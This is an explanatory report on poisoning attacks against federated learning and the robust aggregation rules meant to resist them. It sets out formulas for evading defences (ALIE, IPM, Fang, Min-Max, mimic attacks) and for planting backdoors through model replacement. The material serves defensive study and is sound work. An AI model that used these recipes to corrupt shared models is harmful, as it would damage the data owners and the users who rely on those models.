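# Dynamic defences against Byzantine poisoning in federated learning, and how they fare against different attacks

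## Federated learning and the fixed rules for combining updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold typed messages and photographs that are useful for training but too private to collect.

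Because the server never sees the data, it can't check whether an update came from honest training. A faulty or hostile client can send any numbers at all. Computer scientists call such a client Byzantine, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. In a poisoning attack, a client deliberately corrupts its data or its updates to damage the shared model.

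The earliest defences replace the server's averaging step with a more robust formula and keep the formula and its settings fixed throughout training. From 2018 onwards, researchers also built dynamic defences, which revise the formula, its settings or the trust placed in each client during training. Most dynamic defences incorporate fixed formulas, so this report describes those first.

### One training round

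Training proceeds in rounds. In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, a round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$, a list of numbers that may run to millions.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its data into small batches and goes through them one at a time, each time shifting the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch. It may make several passes over its data.
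3. The client sends its new parameters $w_k$ back. This amounts to sending the update $x_k = w_k - w_t$.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a weight proportional to the number of examples it holds.

With $n_k$ examples on client $k$ and $N$ examples on all the participating clients together, the fourth step is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, x_k .$$

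The long local training in step 2 reduces communication, which helps because phones upload slowly but compute fairly fast. McMahan and colleagues used it to cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending an update after every step. A client can instead take a single step using all its data, in which case its update is the gradient (the direction of steepest change in its error) times a step size. Most of the mathematical guarantees below cover this simpler case.

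McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that "send corrupted updates" only in a list of practical problems they left for others. To see the effect of one corrupted update, suppose five clients with equally many examples train a model that has a single parameter. Four honest clients send the updates 2, 4, 5 and 9, which average 5. If the fifth client sends 100, the average of all five is 24. If it sends −70, the average is −10. The fifth client can make the average equal any number $U$ by sending $5U - 20$.

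Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines update vectors of any length using a weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight, one Byzantine client that knows the other updates can make the server adopt any vector it chooses. Reweighting doesn't help unless the server gives the bad client a weight of zero, which requires knowing which client is bad.

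An attack can succeed without sending extreme numbers. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) spread a set of handwritten digits over 40 machines and had 5% of them train on wrong labels, with every 0 marked as 9, every 1 as 8 and so on. The corrupted machines computed their gradients normally, but accuracy under plain averaging still fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists FedAvg as vulnerable to deceitful updates, uneven data and outliers.

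From here on, $n$ is the number of clients whose updates reach the server in a round, $f$ is the number of those that are Byzantine, and $f/n$ is the share of malicious clients. Theorists usually assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine clients know the server's formula, see the honest updates and coordinate with one another. They must also be a minority. If half or more of the clients are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee anything useful in general, because the server cannot identify the honest clients.

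Honest clients' data also differ from one another, which is called data heterogeneity. Two people's phones may hold messages in different dialects, and some people type far more than others. Such data are usually called "non-IID", meaning that they are not independent samples from one common distribution. Heterogeneity makes honest updates point in different directions, like the 2 and the 9 above, and it sets the limit on what any robust formula can do.

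### Rules that replace the average

An aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine $n$ updates into one. The robust rules below usually count each client once, regardless of how much data it claims to hold.

The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and returns the middle value. Writing $[x]_j$ for the $j$-th coordinate of a vector,

$$[\mathrm{Med}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_j,\dots,[x_n]_j\big).$$

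If five clients send 2, 4, 5, 9 and 100, the median is 5, and it would still be 5 if the last client sent a million.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. It throws away the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest:

$$[\mathrm{TrMean}_\beta(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_j} x ,$$

where $U_j$ holds the values that remain. With $\beta = 0.2$ and five clients, one value goes from each end. That leaves 4, 5 and 9, whose mean is 6. The honest 2 has gone along with the malicious 100, which is the price of trimming symmetrically.

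Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors and returns one of them unchanged. A natural first idea would be to return the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat that. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the vectors away from the honest group, and its partner sends a vector at that average, which is the point where the total squared distance is smallest. Krum avoids the trap by ignoring distant vectors. Each update gets a score,

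$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains only the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $x_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result. In the example $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The update 4 has neighbours 5 and 2 and scores $1+4=5$. The scores of 5, 2 and 9 are 10, 13 and 41, and 100 scores 17,306. Krum returns 4. The proof behind it requires $2f+2<n$, which five clients with one bad one just satisfy.

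Returning a single update wastes the work of everyone else, so practitioners mostly prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several:

$$\mathrm{MultiKrum}_m(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S_m} x_i ,$$

with $S_m$ the $m$ updates that have the lowest scores. (Blanchard and colleagues originally picked them one at a time, recomputing the scores after each pick.) With $m=4$ it drops the 100 and returns 5, exactly the honest average.

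Papers sometimes use the same name for different rules. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a variant of Krum that scores each update against its $n-f-1$ nearest neighbours, one more than the original, and so tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$. In the example with five numbers, this changes Krum's choice from 4 to 5.

Bulyan answers a weakness of distance-based rules that *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) set out. In a model with millions of parameters, an update can be badly wrong in one coordinate while its overall distance from the others looks ordinary. Bulyan therefore works in two stages. It first runs a base rule, usually Krum, over and over, setting the winner aside each time, until it has $\theta = n-2f$ updates. Then, for each coordinate, it averages the $\theta-2f$ selected values closest to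 their median:

$$[\mathrm{Bulyan}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \frac{1}{\theta-2f}\sum_{i\in M_j}[x_i]_j ,$$

where $M_j$ indexes those values. This takes many clients. Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$, or, as *A Little Is Enough* (2019) puts it, at most $(n-3)/4$ corrupted workers. It can't run on the five-client example at all. Seven clients are the minimum for one bad one, and then it selects five updates and averages three values per coordinate.

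The table below gives the results for three possible messages from the fifth client. The honest updates are fixed at 2, 4, 5 and 9, so their average is 5.

| Rule | Fifth client sends 100 | Sends −100 | Sends 2.1 | Settings needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24 | −16 | 4.42 | none |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 4 | none |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | 6 | 3.67 | 3.7 | $\beta$, at least the malicious share |
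| Krum, $f=1$ | 4 | 4 | 2.1 | $f$ |
| Multi-Krum, $f=1$, $m=4$ | 5 | 5 | 3.28 | $f$ and $m$ |
| Bulyan | cannot run | cannot run | cannot run | $f$ and a base rule |

In the column for 2.1, the plain average comes closer to the honest average than any of the robust rules, although it is useless against 100. The malicious client has sent a number just beside the lowest honest update, and Krum selects it because two updates close together lower each other's scores. Multi-Krum keeps the malicious 2.1 and discards the honest 9. The more effective attacks stay inside the spread of honest updates rather than sending an outlier like 100.

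### The robustness guarantee

Different papers used to prove different properties for their rules, which made the rules hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a single criterion that much of the field has since adopted. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates is at most a constant times the variance of the honest updates. In symbols, a rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

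$$\big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\big\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The inequality has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which $n-f$ clients are the honest ones. A smaller $\kappa$ means a better rule. In the example the honest variance is $(9+1+0+16)/4 = 6.5$. When the fifth client sends 2.1, Krum's squared error is $2.9^2 = 8.41$, about 1.3 times the variance, so Krum's $\kappa$ cannot be below 1.3 for five clients and one bad one. The plain average has no finite $\kappa$, since its error grows without limit.

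No rule can bring $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose that one of five clients is malicious, and that four send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is malicious, the honest updates are all 0 and their variance is zero, so a robust rule must output exactly 0. If one of the zeros is malicious instead, the server receives the same five numbers, so the rule must still output 0. The honest average is now 1/4 and the honest variance is 3/16, so the output has a squared error of 1/16. This is a third of the variance, which matches the bound exactly, since $f/(n-2f) = 1/3$ when $n = 5$ and $f = 1$.

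This floor rises quickly with the share of malicious clients, from 0.125 at 10% to 0.33 at 20%, 2 at 40% and 4.5 at 45%. Allouah and colleagues give coefficients, up to constant factors, of $r(1+r)$ for the trimmed mean, $1+r$ for Krum and $(1+r)^2$ for the median, where $r = f/(n-2f)$. As the malicious share approaches zero, so does the trimmed mean's coefficient, but those of Krum and the median approach 1 because both rules ignore most of the information in the honest updates even when almost no clients are malicious.

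Multi-Krum was missing from that list. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a rule's best possible coefficient, $\kappa^*$, as the largest possible ratio of squared error to honest variance, and give lower and upper bounds for it. For ten clients, one of them malicious, their formulas put $\kappa^*$ between 0.8 and about 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and about 2.6 for Multi-Krum with $m=n-f$. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show which rule is better in the worst case, although they are consistent with the preference for Multi-Krum in practice. Bareilles and colleagues present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is a little too strong, since the 2022 paper on resilient averaging had already proved a closely related property for the variant with the extra neighbour.

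### Why differences between honest clients weaken it

The error that the guarantee permits grows with the variance of the honest updates. A malicious update has to resemble the honest ones to survive. This limits the harm it can do when honest updates agree closely, but when they are widely scattered, it can lie far from the average and still look like the work of an honest client with unusual data. The rule can also wrongly discard updates from honest clients whose data is unusual.

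Allouah and colleagues carried this through to the trained model. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on heterogeneity: at any setting of the parameters, the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance of at most $G^2$ from their own mean. If the server runs gradient descent for $T$ rounds with a $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, and the honest clients' average loss $\mathcal L_H$ is smooth with constant $L$, then the final model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

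$$\|\nabla \mathcal L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal L_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal L^*)}{T} .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal L^*$ the lowest possible loss. The left side measures how far training still is from a point where the honest clients' loss has levelled off. More rounds of training shrink the second term on the right but not the first. Changing the algorithm can't remove the first term either, because an error of order $(f/n)\,G^2$ is unavoidable for any method. This error disappears only when honest clients have identical losses, so that $G=0$. Even then, clients that estimate their gradients from small random batches produce noisy updates, and *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) describes how malicious clients can hide a bias inside that noise in every round.

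The effect is large in practice. In 2023 experiments, Allouah and colleagues split a dataset of handwritten digits very unevenly among 17 clients, made four of them Byzantine and ran five different attacks. Training with no attacker reached 98% accuracy. Under the attack that hurt each rule most, accuracy was 27% for the trimmed mean, 19% for the median and 10% for Krum, which is no better than random guessing.

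Their remedy was to mix the updates before combining them. The server first replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, and then applies the ordinary rule. Mixing shrinks the spread of the honest updates and lowers $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. With this step the worst results rose to between 70% and 79%, a big improvement but still some 20 points short of training without an attacker. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing such rules, warn that robust rules can still mistake honest updates for outliers when clients' data differ strongly.

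### What the server does not know

All these guarantees take $f$ as given, so someone has to set it before training starts, but in a real deployment nobody knows the right value. The median is the exception because it doesn't need this setting, but it has the larger coefficient given above. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that the median can also fail on skewed data with no attacker present.

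Underestimating the number of malicious clients can be disastrous. Suppose two of five clients are malicious and both send 100, while the three honest clients send 2, 4 and 5. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end averages 4, 5 and 100 to get 36.3. Overestimating the number is safer but reduces accuracy in every round, because the rule discards honest updates. Yin and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean's error bound grows with $\beta$, the share the server chose to trim, whatever the true share of malicious clients.

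Even if a server knew the exact share of malicious clients overall, it would not know $f$ for a given round, because it samples clients at random. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server chooses ten per round. On average, two of the ten are malicious. A cautious server might allow for three by trimming three values from each end, but about one round in nine would include four or more malicious clients.

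The best rule depends on the attack, which the server's operator doesn't know in advance. In the 2023 digit experiments, the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, kept 92% accuracy when the malicious clients sent small coordinated shifts, but only 58% when they reversed the sign of their updates. Averaging the updates in random groups before taking the geometric median lowered accuracy to 40% against the small shifts and raised it to 91% against the reversed signs. An operator who knew which attack was coming could have kept accuracy above 90% in both cases.

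The attack can also change during training. Dorfman and colleagues point out that a client may be honest in one round and Byzantine in the next, perhaps because an adversary wants to escape detection or because a software update has opened a security hole. A rule whose settings are fixed at the start treats both rounds the same way.

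## How poisoning attacks differ from one another

A poisoning attack may involve one client with mislabelled photographs or dozens of clients that solve an optimisation problem together in every round. Attacks differ in what the attacker wants, whether it corrupts data or updates, how far its updates lie from the honest ones, what it knows, and how the attack changes over time.

The answers determine what a defender can detect. The server can measure an update's size (the length of the vector), its direction and its distance from the other updates. If the server also holds a validation set, a small set of trusted labelled examples, it can check the model's accuracy with that update applied. Most attacks disturb some of these signals and leave the others looking normal.

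### General damage or a backdoor

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. These inputs often carry a mark called a trigger. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. A malicious client plants such a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of its training images and changing their labels. Some backdoors need no trigger and rely on rare inputs, such as digits in old handwriting.

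Model replacement is a way of planting a backdoor in one step. Suppose a malicious client has trained a model $w^*$ that contains the backdoor. The server adds the average update, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, to the current model $w_t$. Late in training the honest updates are small and largely cancel out, so the client can send

$$x_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(w^* - w_t),$$

and averaging turns the shared model into something close to $w^*$. This is the five-client calculation from the previous section, with the honest total now near zero. Clients rarely know $n$ or $\eta$, but they can estimate the factor by trial and error.

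The factor makes the update conspicuously large. With 50 clients and $\eta=1$, it is 50 times as long as the change the attacker wants. But the resulting shared model still does well on ordinary validation examples. The attacker can also disguise $w^*$ itself by training it to minimise $\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\mathcal L_{\text{ano}}$, where the first term measures classification error and the second measures how abnormal the model looks, for instance by its angle to an ordinary one.

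Untargeted attackers also scale up their updates, because a few bad updates would otherwise have little effect on the average of many. In *Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Martínez-Cámara and colleagues (2020) trained one of 30 clients on wrong labels and scaled up its update. Under plain averaging, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.6% to 15.9%. When five malicious clients shared the same total scaling factor, it fell only to 42.1%.

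### Corrupted data or corrupted updates

In a data poisoning attack, the client's software trains correctly, but on bad examples. Label flipping is the simplest case. With $L$ classes numbered from 0, the attacker replaces each label $l$ with $L-1-l$, as Yin and colleagues did with their digits. Other versions assign labels at random, or change one chosen class into another to cause a specific error. An out-of-distribution attack adds examples that don't belong to the task, such as pictures from another dataset or random noise.

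Both attacks produce updates of ordinary size unless the attacker scales them. Their distance from the honest updates can also look ordinary, especially when honest clients hold different kinds of data. Their poor accuracy on the validation set reveals them.

Data poisoning limits the attacker to updates that training can produce. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) ran an optimisation method for ten days on a graphics processor to create 240 poisoned examples for a set of 6,000 handwritten digits. The examples raised the error rate of a centrally trained model from 10% to 16%. In federated learning with a trimmed mean, where 20 of the 100 clients held the poisoned examples, they raised the error rate only from 12% to 13%. An attack that wrote the malicious updates directly raised it to 27%.

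A random weights attack skips training and sends random numbers. In one common version,

$$x_{\text{mal}} \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2 I),$$

where the attacker chooses the standard deviation $s$. Random numbers have no consistent direction, so they do serious harm only when they are large. Fang and colleagues drew theirs from a distribution fitted to the clients' real parameters and found almost no effect on Krum, the trimmed mean or the median in most of their tests. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues scaled theirs up and reduced plain averaging to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Random updates large enough to do this stand out in size, distance and validation accuracy.

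Sign flipping gives the damage a direction. The client computes its honest update $x$ and sends

$$x_{\text{mal}} = -\lambda x, \qquad \lambda > 0 .$$

With $\lambda=1$, the poisoned update is exactly as long as the honest one, so a check on size does not detect it. But it points in the opposite direction, which a check on direction can catch, and applying it tends to lower validation accuracy.

### How far malicious updates lie from honest ones

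Attackers can avoid standing out by using the spread of the honest updates as cover. Let $\mu$ be the average of the honest updates and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviation in coordinate $j$. The attack from *A Little Is Enough*, usually shortened to ALIE, shifts every coordinate by the same small number of standard deviations:

$$[x_{\text{mal}}]_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}\right),$$

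where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Some versions add the shift instead of subtracting it.

The formula for $z$ comes from counting how many honest clients the attacker needs on its side to control the median. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so 16 of the 40 honest clients must have values even lower than the malicious one. In a normal distribution, 40% of values lie more than about 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, which gives $z \approx 0.25$. The ten malicious values then fill places 17 to 26 in the sorted list, and the median of 50 values lies between places 25 and 26. The median therefore returns the malicious value. (The first version of the paper divides by all 50 clients instead of the 40 honest ones, which gives a less cautious 0.47.)

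Distance-based filters work poorly against this attack because the malicious updates are closer to the mean than the honest ones. Suppose the model has a large number $d$ of parameters, and honest updates vary independently in each with standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical honest update then lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean, while a malicious one lies only $0.25\,\sigma\sqrt d$ from it. Any cut-off strict enough to remove the malicious updates would also remove nearly all the honest ones.

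With these numbers, Krum even picks a malicious update over the honest ones. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. The squared distance is about $2d\sigma^2$ between two honest updates, about $1.06\,d\sigma^2$ between an honest and a malicious one, and zero between two malicious ones. An honest update therefore scores about $67\,d\sigma^2$ and a malicious one about $31\,d\sigma^2$.

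Checking one coordinate at a time doesn't help against ALIE either, since a value 0.25 standard deviations from the mean is unremarkable. It would catch the attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, which puts the whole distortion into one coordinate. In a model with a million parameters, that coordinate could be off by about 1,000 standard deviations without making the update unusually distant. ALIE's updates look normal in size, distance and individual coordinates, but they are suspiciously similar to one another and produce a steady drift in one direction. In the 2019 experiments, corrupting 20% of clients was enough to cut accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

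Inner product manipulation, or IPM, uses the average honest update instead of the spread:

$$x_{\text{mal}} = -\varepsilon\,\mu, \qquad \varepsilon > 0 .$$

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both ALIE and IPM as $\mu + \zeta a$, with $a=-\sigma$ for ALIE and $a=-\mu$ for IPM. Setting $\zeta=1.1$ for IPM gives $-0.1\mu$, a short vector pointing opposite to $\mu$.

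In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) designed IPM to exploit a gap in the usual guarantees, which limit how far an aggregation rule's output can be from the honest average. As training converges, the honest average shrinks towards zero while the noise in individual updates remains, so an output can be within the permitted distance and still point the wrong way. In their example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five updates is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average.

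The attacker's best value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the aggregation rule. Xie and colleagues found that a small $\varepsilon$ defeats Krum, because the malicious updates stay close to the honest ones and to each other, while a large $\varepsilon$ defeats the median. To reverse a plain average with 20% malicious clients, $\varepsilon$ has to exceed 4. The malicious updates stand out by their direction whether $\varepsilon$ is small or large, but by their size only when it is large. The main demonstration made 11 of 25 clients malicious for Krum and 12 for the median, close to the most that either rule can tolerate, so it provides little evidence about attacks by small minorities.

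ALIE leaves some room unused. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, proposed two attacks that go as far as the honest updates' own distances allow. Both send $x_{\text{mal}} = \mu + \gamma p$, where $p$ is a fixed harmful direction such as $-\mu/\|\mu\|$, $-\sigma$ or $-\mathrm{sign}(\mu)$, and search for the largest $\gamma$ that meets a condition. For Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

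$$\max_i \|x_{\text{mal}}-x_i\| \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

For Min-Sum, its total squared distance to the honest updates may not exceed that of the most remote honest update:

$$\sum_i \|x_{\text{mal}}-x_i\|^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over honest clients. In the simplified population of 50 clients above, both conditions allow a shift of about one standard deviation per coordinate, four times that of ALIE, though Min-Sum is slightly stricter. The malicious updates stay within the normal range of size and distance, but they are all the same vector, and a check on direction may reveal the attack when $p$ opposes the honest average.

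The mimic attack uses no distortion at all. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed new attacks for clients with differing data, and in this one every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client $i^*$:

$$x_{\text{mal}} = x_{i^*} .$$

If four honest clients send 2, 4, 5 and 9 and a fifth, malicious client copies the 2, Krum returns 2. The shared model then reflects one client's data too strongly and neglects the rest. The copy has the same size, direction, distance and validation accuracy as an honest update, so the main sign of the attack is the duplication, which a little added noise would blur. The attack has almost no effect when all the honest clients send nearly the same update.

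### What the attacker knows

Sign flipping requires only the client's own update, but ALIE, IPM, Min-Max and Min-Sum use statistics of the honest updates. An attacker who can't see those updates can estimate the statistics by first training honestly on the malicious clients' data. *A Little Is Enough* uses this method when clients' data are similar. The estimate becomes less reliable as clients' data diverge, or when the attacker controls only a few clients.

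The attacker may also know the server's aggregation rule. The Fang attack, from the 2019 paper by Fang and colleagues, uses this knowledge to push the model as far as possible against its normal direction of change. Let $s$ be a vector with $+1$ for each parameter that would increase without an attack and $-1$ for each that would decrease. If $F$ is the server's rule, the attacker chooses the malicious updates that maximise

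$$s^{\top}\big(F(\text{honest behaviour}) - F(\text{attack})\big).$$

Against Krum, the attacker sends $-\lambda s$ from one client and nearly identical vectors from the others, so that the server doesn't spot exact copies. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum would select the malicious update.

The version for the trimmed mean and the median treats each parameter separately. If a parameter would increase, all malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one, and if it would decrease, just above the highest. More extreme values would not move the result any further. With honest updates of 2, 4, 5 and 9, a fifth client that sends 1.9 reduces the trimmed mean to 3.67, as −100 did in the previous section, but is less conspicuous. An attacker that can't see the honest values aims three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean. The Krum version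 disguises malicious updates by giving them a good distance score, while this version does so by avoiding extreme values. Both push parameters against their normal direction of change, but this version also puts the malicious clients at the edge of the range in one coordinate after another.

Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker more against the trimmed mean than against Krum. In the digit experiments with 20 malicious clients out of 100, the error rate under Krum rose from 14% to 72% when the attacker had to estimate the honest updates, and to 80% when it could see them. Under the trimmed mean, the error rate rose from 12% to 23% with estimates and to 52% when the attacker could see the updates.

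Most of these attacks also assume that the malicious clients coordinate, since the clients send the same or nearly the same vector. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which the clients do not coordinate.

### Tailored attacks and strong attacks

An attack is tailored if the attacker computes it against a particular aggregation rule (AGR). *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls tailored attacks "AGR-adaptive" and attacks that need no knowledge of the rule "AGR-agnostic". A strong attack is one that does a lot of damage, whether or not the attacker knew the rule.

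A tailored attack can be devastating against its intended target and weak elsewhere. Fang and colleagues tested this by computing attacks for one rule and using them on another:

| Error rate on handwritten digits | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Attack computed for Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Attack computed for the trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

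The attack computed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. A server that changes its aggregation rule could therefore avoid much of the damage if the attacker has prepared for a different rule from the one in use.

However, knowing the aggregation rule doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker couldn't see the honest updates. The Fang attack, which used the rule, reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, while ALIE, which didn't, reduced it by 30. Their own attack tailored to the rule reduced accuracy by 45.6 points, and their best attack without the rule reduced it by 44.5, so knowing the rule added little here once the attacker made good use of the honest updates' spread. Their data was spread evenly across clients, whereas Fang and colleagues had used uneven data, which gives the Fang attack more scope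 to do damage.

A general attack can also be tailored to the defence. In the software library by González and colleagues, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM try many values of $z$ or $\varepsilon$ against the server's rule in each round and keep the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. A test against "ALIE" may therefore use a fixed shift or one fitted to the defence, and the fitted shift is the harder test.

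### How the attack behaves over time

Some attacks, such as model replacement, can install a backdoor in a single round, although later honest training may erase it. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack in which the attacker had to take part in every round to keep the backdoor working. A later method, Neurotoxin, makes the backdoor last longer by changing mainly the parameters that honest clients seldom update.

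Time-coupled attacks make small distortions that add up over many rounds. Zhang and colleagues put ALIE and IPM in this group. Suppose ALIE shifts the median by 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction each round and the spread of honest updates stays the same. After 100 rounds the shifts total 25 standard deviations. Honest noise would add up to only about two standard deviations in the example with 40 honest clients, because its direction varies from round to round and it mostly cancels. Honest training pulls against the drift, so the real displacement would be smaller than 25. However, a server that examines each round separately would have a shift of at most 0.25 to detect each time.

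Fang and colleagues found that training error kept falling while their attack ran in every round, even though the model was heading towards a much worse result than it would have reached without the attack. A defence that restores an earlier model when error suddenly rises would therefore not have responded.

Attackers can also exploit a defence's use of past rounds. They can switch which clients misbehave, or target centred clipping, a rule that limits updates relative to the previous round's result. Or they can keep malicious updates consistent over time, as the PoisonedFL attack does.

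The table sets out the usual form of each attack. "Estimated" means that the attacker can work from its own clients' data.

| Attack | Aim | What it corrupts | Distance from honest updates | Knowledge needed | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | General damage or a chosen error | Labels | Often ordinary, unless scaled | Own data | Repeats each round |
| Out-of-distribution data | General damage | Training examples | Often ordinary, unless scaled | Own data | Repeats each round |
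| Random weights | General damage | Update | Large when harmful | None | Errors partly cancel |
| Sign flipping | General damage | Update | Depends on $\lambda$; opposite direction | Own update | Repeats each round |
| ALIE | General damage or a backdoor | Update | Very small | Honest mean and spread, seen or estimated | Small shifts add up |
| IPM | General damage | Update | Small or large, depending on $\varepsilon$ | Honest mean, seen or estimated | Small reversals add up |
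| Fang | General damage | Update | As far as the target rule allows | The rule; honest updates, seen or estimated | Deviations add up |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | General damage | Update | Up to the limit set by honest distances | Honest updates, seen or estimated | Recomputed each round |
| Mimic | General damage | Update | Zero from the copied client | One honest update | Bias builds if the same client is copied |
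| Model replacement | Backdoor | Data and update | Very large | Rough values of $n$ and $\eta$ | Can work in one round |

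## What makes a defence dynamic

Attacks and defences can both change during training. Researchers call a defence dynamic if it changes in this way, but they use the word loosely, so some defences are called dynamic in one paper and static in another.

### The server's state

Besides the clients' updates and the current model, an aggregation rule may need other information, which makes up its state. The state can include numerical settings, such as the share $\beta$ that a trimmed mean removes, a score or record for each client, and the name of the rule in use. If $s_t$ is the state in round $t$ and $F$ is the server's procedure, the combined update is

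$$R_t = F(x_1^t,\dots,x_n^t;\; s_t).$$

In a static defence, the operator chooses the state before training and the server uses it in every round. In a dynamic defence, the server computes a new state as training goes on:

$$s_t = U(s_{t-1};\; x_1^t,\dots,x_n^t;\; V;\; \omega_t),$$

where $V$ is the server's trusted data and $\omega_t$ is a random draw. The procedure $U$ may use all of these inputs or only one of them. Information from past rounds enters through $s_{t-1}$. The model has to stay outside the state, because every method carries the model from one round to the next, and even plain averaging would otherwise be dynamic.

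These equations would allow every robust rule to count as dynamic, which would make the word useless for comparing them. Krum, for example, picks a different client from round toround. It could be written as a weighted sum in which the chosen client has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. If we called those weights its state, Krum would then seem to keep revising its trust in each client. The trimmed mean and the median could be described in the same way, one parameter at a time.

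Suppose the server has the same model and receives the same client updates in round 10 and again in round 500. A defence is dynamic if its combined update can differ between the two rounds. Krum fails this replay test because it selects the same client both times.

A defence that fails the replay test still counts as dynamic if, during training, the server works out a setting that the operator would have to choose in advance in a fixed version of the same rule. Krum also fails this test, because the operator sets $f$ once, before training. The median fails too, because it has no settings.

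### Cases near the boundary

Clipping shows why the second test is useful. It shortens every update longer than some limit $C$ to exactly that length. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, compared a fixed limit with Adaptive Robust Clipping, or ARC, which takes the limit from the current updates. ARC shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest, with

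$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f}{n}(n-f) \right\rfloor .$$

With 13 clients, three of them malicious, $k$ is 4, so ARC shrinks the four longest updates to the length of the fifth longest. ARC keeps no record of earlier rounds and fails the replay test, but it is dynamic because it computes a limit that the operator would otherwise have to choose. The operator still has to supply $f$.

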